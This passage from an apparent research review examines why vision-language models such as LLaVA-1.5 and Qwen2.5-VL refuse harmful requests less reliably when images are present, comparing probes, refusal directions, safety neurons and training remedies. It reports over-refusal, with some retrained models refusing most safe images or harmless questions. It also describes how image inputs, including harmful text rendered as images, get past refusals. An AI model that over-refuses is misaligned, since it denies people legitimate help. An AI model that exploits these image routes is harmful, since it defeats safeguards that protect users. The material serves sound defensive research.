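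Their argument is partly mathematical. Suppose every concept has one vector in an image model and another in a text model. A single linear map can turn all the image vectors into the matching text vectors only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image model, the same sum must hold in the text model.

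Gideoni and colleagues tested relations between concepts with 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. The right answer was among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time with text models, but less than 45% of the time with image models. They conclude that no linear map can fully align the two kinds of model.

This conclusion is too broad for LVLMs. Relations that hold in text but not in images rule out an exact map from text to images, but an LVLM needs a map from images to text. Under the same theorem, that map could still exist, because it can discard visual details that the text lacks, such as the exact shade of a green wall. To refuse, the model has to preserve even less of the picture, only whatever makes it harmful.

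In a more relevant experiment, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image encoder that had never learned from text, and removed all examples of certain concepts, such as zebras and pizza, from the image-text training pairs. The encoder and the language model each knew these concepts, but the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. If alignment extends this poorly to concepts missing from the training pairs, TGA might also struggle with harmful content that LLaVA's data rarely show. That could be one reason for its low score on blood. However, standard LVLMs should be less vulnerable to this failure because they use encoders such as CLIP that have already learned from text.

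In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of common visual failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero on two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning. None of these tests measured refusals, and Gideoni and colleagues caution that they have not yet shown that fixing the misalignment reduces failures.

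*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports a similar correlation for safety. LVLMs with a larger distance between image and text tokens after pre-training tended to give more unsafe responses. Adding a penalty on that distance during pre-training reduced the distance, and the reduction lasted through fine-tuning. TGA offers more direct evidence because Xu and colleagues changed the alignment and then measured refusals. But without a run on mismatched captions, the rise in refusals could still come from something other than a closer match in meaning.

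## Three other explanations and the evidence that divides them

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the hidden states of the image tokens. Other researchers attribute it to the hidden state of the last input token, to visual training data that contain almost no refusals, or to a refusal mechanism that responds mainly to text.

### A shift towards "safe"

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, found that adding even a blank image to harmful written requests moved the model's hidden states away from those for text alone, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.91% to 56.87%. Mismatched image tokens can't easily explain this modality shift, because the harmful words are still present as text.

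In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the direction of the shift. They paired safe and unsafe requests with related images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. For every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to sort requests into safe and unsafe using only the last token's hidden state.

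On text, the probes reached about 90% accuracy at the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%. On image inputs, the text-trained probes labelled about 95% of the safe requests and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The shift also pointed more strongly towards "safe" for unsafe requests that the models answered than for those they refused.

However, the 65% accuracy suggests that images do more than shift the hidden states. If an image moved every hidden state by the same amount, a probe trained on image inputs would still separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, with its dividing line in a new place. The lower accuracy means that the last token's state has lost much of the difference between safe and unsafe inputs, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

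Zou and colleagues also tested a correction called ShiftDC, which removes the part of the shift that lies along the direction from unsafe to safe text:

corrected state = image state − part of (image state − caption state) along the safety direction

The corrected state matches the caption version along that direction. On MM-SafetyBench requests that combined a generated picture with typed words, ShiftDC cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 70.5% to 43.6%, below the 49.2% rate for text.

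But on pictures without typed words, the uncorrected model gave harmful answers only 45.4% of the time, slightly less often than on text. Two of the other four models also gave harmful answers less often on these pictures than on text. These results count against the idea that any image makes a request look safer.

### Testing refusal with an image present

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the refusal mechanism still works when there is an image. They calculated a refusal direction from text at one layer of each model by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average state for refused harmful ones. They then measured how far they had to push the state for each of 20 harmless image inputs along this direction before the model refused, and used the median distance as their threshold.

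Next, they applied a push of that size to 50 harmless image inputs in each of four models. The models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs when pushed along the refusal direction, 0% to 8% when pushed the opposite way, and 0% to 18% when pushed at right angles to it.

The high rates are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the size of the push because it caused refusals in inputs like these. The contrast with the other directions is more informative, although a single direction at right angles is a weak control because most directions in such a large space probably have little effect on refusals. The experiment shows that a direction found in text can still trigger a refusal when an image is present, but it doesn't explain why harmful images fail to trigger one without the push.

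In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of harmful text requests exceeded the text threshold, but only 42.59% of their image versions exceeded the image threshold. For Llama-3.2-Vision, the figures were 88.99% and 51.85%. The image threshold is a distance from harmless image inputs, so a shift common to all images can't explain the drop. Many harmful image inputs are too close to harmless ones to exceed it, which fits the low probe accuracy.

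Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MMAligner, trains the model to move harmful image inputs just past the threshold while leaving harmless ones where they are. It used 200 harmful image-text pairs. The four models then refused an average of 99.81% of 772 unseen requests, and their scores on two general benchmarks fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%. On SaLAD, a separate benchmark of everyday safety situations, refusals rose from 23.75% to 75.00%.

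Some of these refusals are deflections. In the published examples, the retrained LLaVA-1.6-Mistral describes harmful images without declining the request, and the judge counts this as refusing. The method's success also doesn't show why refusals originally failed on images, because training on harmful examples could teach a model to detect harm it had previously missed.

### Visual training with almost no refusals

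In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the training data. In visual instruction tuning, nearly every reference answer does what the user asked. They argue that this teaches the model to comply whenever there is an image, even though it can still tell which requests are harmful.

To test this, the researchers replaced one answer with a stock refusal in each of 2,000 conversations about medical images. They then fine-tuned four LVLMs on a mix of these conversations and 5,000 ordinary training examples. None of the added refusals concerned a harmful request, yet the models went from failing to refuse between 93% and 100% of MM-SafetyBench requests to failing to refuse under 6%.

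LLaVA-1.5-7B refused more than 94% of harmful requests and answered 99.9% of questions from its ordinary training set. Refusals made up 28.57% of the mixture, so a model that had only learned to refuse at that rate would have answered about 70% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-1.5-7B could already distinguish the requests it should refuse.

The model could also have learned to refuse unfamiliar material. In training, it saw refusals only with medical images and compliance only with ordinary LLaVA data, and MM-SafetyBench's pictures with typed phrases differ from both. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 88.4% of questions in MMInstruct, a harmless dataset from outside the training mixture. Wang and colleagues attribute the unanswered questions to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data. Unfamiliarity alone seems unlikely to explain a refusal rate above 94%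 on harmful requests, but a fair test would use harmless phrases typed in the same layout.

The proportion of refusals matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues made refusals 2% or 5% of the full visual instruction tuning data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model still failed to refuse about 60% of requests in MM-SafetyBench and more than 99% of those in FigStep, a benchmark of harmful instructions shown as images of text. A few refusals in the original data would probably not have prevented the problem.

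Training on too many refusals causes a different problem. Zhang and colleagues report that this recipe made models refuse nearly all harmful requests but also caused severe over-refusal and large losses on general benchmarks. They describe their version as 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and mention no ordinary examples like the 5,000 in the original, so their result isn't a fair test of the original mixture. It is still evidence against using a high proportion of refusals, as is an earlier result from Wang and colleagues. When refusals made up two-thirds of a training set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 52% of harmless text questions in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 90.4% under Wang and colleagues' own recipe.

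### A mechanism that mainly reads text

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched ten LVLMs for neurons (single numerical features within a layer) that contribute to refusals. The researchers first tested refusals of harmful text, then used the same criteria for harmful images paired with a neutral question. They found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons in each model but no more than nine visual ones, and two models had no visual ones.

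They also measured refusals while varying the question and the image separately. The neutral question asked for the steps of the activity shown, while the harmless question had nothing to do with the image. These are the average refusal rates across the ten models:

| Question | No image | Harmful picture | Picture of harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Neutral | Not applicable | 65.3% | 87.5% |
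| Unrelated and harmless | 2.6% | 18.0% | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. The top row supports this, since changing the image had little effect on refusals when the question was openly harmful. The bottom row is weaker support, because a model should answer an unrelated harmless question whatever the image shows. In the middle row, only the image could reveal the harm, and the models still refused about two-thirds of the time on average.

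Silencing the text neurons greatly reduced refusals of openly harmful questions. It also reduced refusals of harmful pictures with the neutral question in nine of the ten models, by about half as much on average, so neurons found using text also contribute to refusals of pictures. Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect, but this result is less informative because the two interventions differed greatly in size. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, had 105 text neurons and only one visual neuron.

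The researchers then looked for directions in hidden-state space that separate harmful from harmless inputs. They report that about five directions capture the effect for text, while the effect for images keeps growing up to at least 50. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL. Removing five text directions lowered its refusal rate by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. For images, removing five lowered it by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53.

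Removing random directions also had an effect, which was larger for images than for text. After subtracting this effect, the reduction for images was 22 points with five directions and 28 with 50, so most of it was already present with five. The text effect was small throughout, so it is hard to say where it levelled off. These results only modestly support a sharp contrast between five and 50 directions.

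The researchers acknowledge several other limits:

- They intervened only in the backbone, so they couldn't tell whether the many visual directions were specific to safety or reflected the general complexity of images.
- One source supplied 82.5% of the harmful images they used to find visual neurons.
- They chose the 472 harmful requests for the refusal tests because models reliably refused them as text.
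- A single judge model scored the refusals.

### Does the model register the harm?

If a model doesn't recognise what is harmful in a picture, correcting a shift or a habit of compliance won't be enough. Evidence from video suggests that recognition is often good. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on harmful videos. The models labelled the main features with 81% to 96% accuracy, but still gave harmful answers 48.33% of the time on average when the question sounded harmless, and 35.84% when the question about the same videos was openly harmful.

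The models' hidden states suggest why refusals learned from text can fail on video. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question produced a weaker tendency to refuse than harmful text alone. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues instructed the models to reason in words about harmful visual content and base their decision on it, the average rate of harmful answers fell to 0.80%. The instruction also called for refusals, so greater caution in general may explain part of the drop.

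Qwen3-VL's advice on the firearm showed that a model can recognise content without treating it as dangerous. This reconciles the video results with the weak separation that Zou and colleagues found at the last token. Their result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that models can identify harmful image requests, because both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B. The information may be in other tokens or in a form that a linear probe misses. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may be responding partly to the unusual format of the test.

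### Do images and text share one refusal mechanism?

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Its method, MARS, takes a refusal direction from text and strengthens it in inputs whose hidden states already point partly in that direction. To correct for the general effect of images, the researchers first had to average the hidden states for plain, randomly coloured images and subtract that average from each input's state.

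With this correction, Qwen3-VL refused to caption 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, and 2.2% of safe ones, up from 0.1%. Gemma 3's refusals on unsafe images rose less, from 18.2% to 43.3%. Without the correction, another model, Molmo2, refused 99.2% of safe images. So the direction found in text works for images, but only after the researchers remove something that images add.

Before the correction, image inputs leaned towards refusal whether they were safe or not. Zou and colleagues instead found a shift towards "safe". The two studies used different models and reference points, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that images always shift a model in the same direction. Both results are compatible with the broader claim that images make it harder for a model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

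These results, together with the silenced text neurons, suggest that images and text share at least the later part of the refusal process, though they may differ in how reliably harmful content reaches it. Some of the explanations would then be compatible. Training on compliant answers could teach a model to place image inputs far from refusal, and a mechanism built around text might respond poorly to image tokens because their hidden states don't match those of words.

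The explanations predict different results when a harmful written request comes with a blank image. If images cause a shift, or if models tend to comply whenever an image is present, the blank image should reduce refusals. If the refusal mechanism responds to the text, or fails only because harmful image tokens don't resemble words, models should still refuse. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B fits the first prediction. In the ten newer models, adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by between −7 and +10 points, which fits the second much better. Models reliably refuse the requests used in that test, so subtler requests might still show an effect.

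### Does a remedy need harmful images?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that closing the gap will probably require training signals applied directly to visual representations. Those signals do not have to involve harmful images. Wang and colleagues used refusals of harmless medical questions, and MARS used text and plain colours. TGA used mostly ordinary images and captions, with more modest results.

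Zhang and colleagues did use harmful examples, but they limit their claim to requests whose harm can be expressed in text. They exclude pornographic images and other harms that exist only in the picture because, they argue, a backbone never trained to refuse something has no refusal to reactivate. Pornographic images make up about two-fifths of the test by Xu and colleagues, so MMAligner's 99% doesn't show that the method would fix much of the failure they measured.

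The captioning results for MARS suggest that refusals derived from text can extend to unsafe images even when the text contains no harmful request. Training on harmful images doesn't necessarily make refusals more precise. In the same comparison, SASA, a defence that used multimodal safety data, raised Gemma 3's refusals of unsafe images to 90.0% but also made it refuse 71.1% of safe ones.
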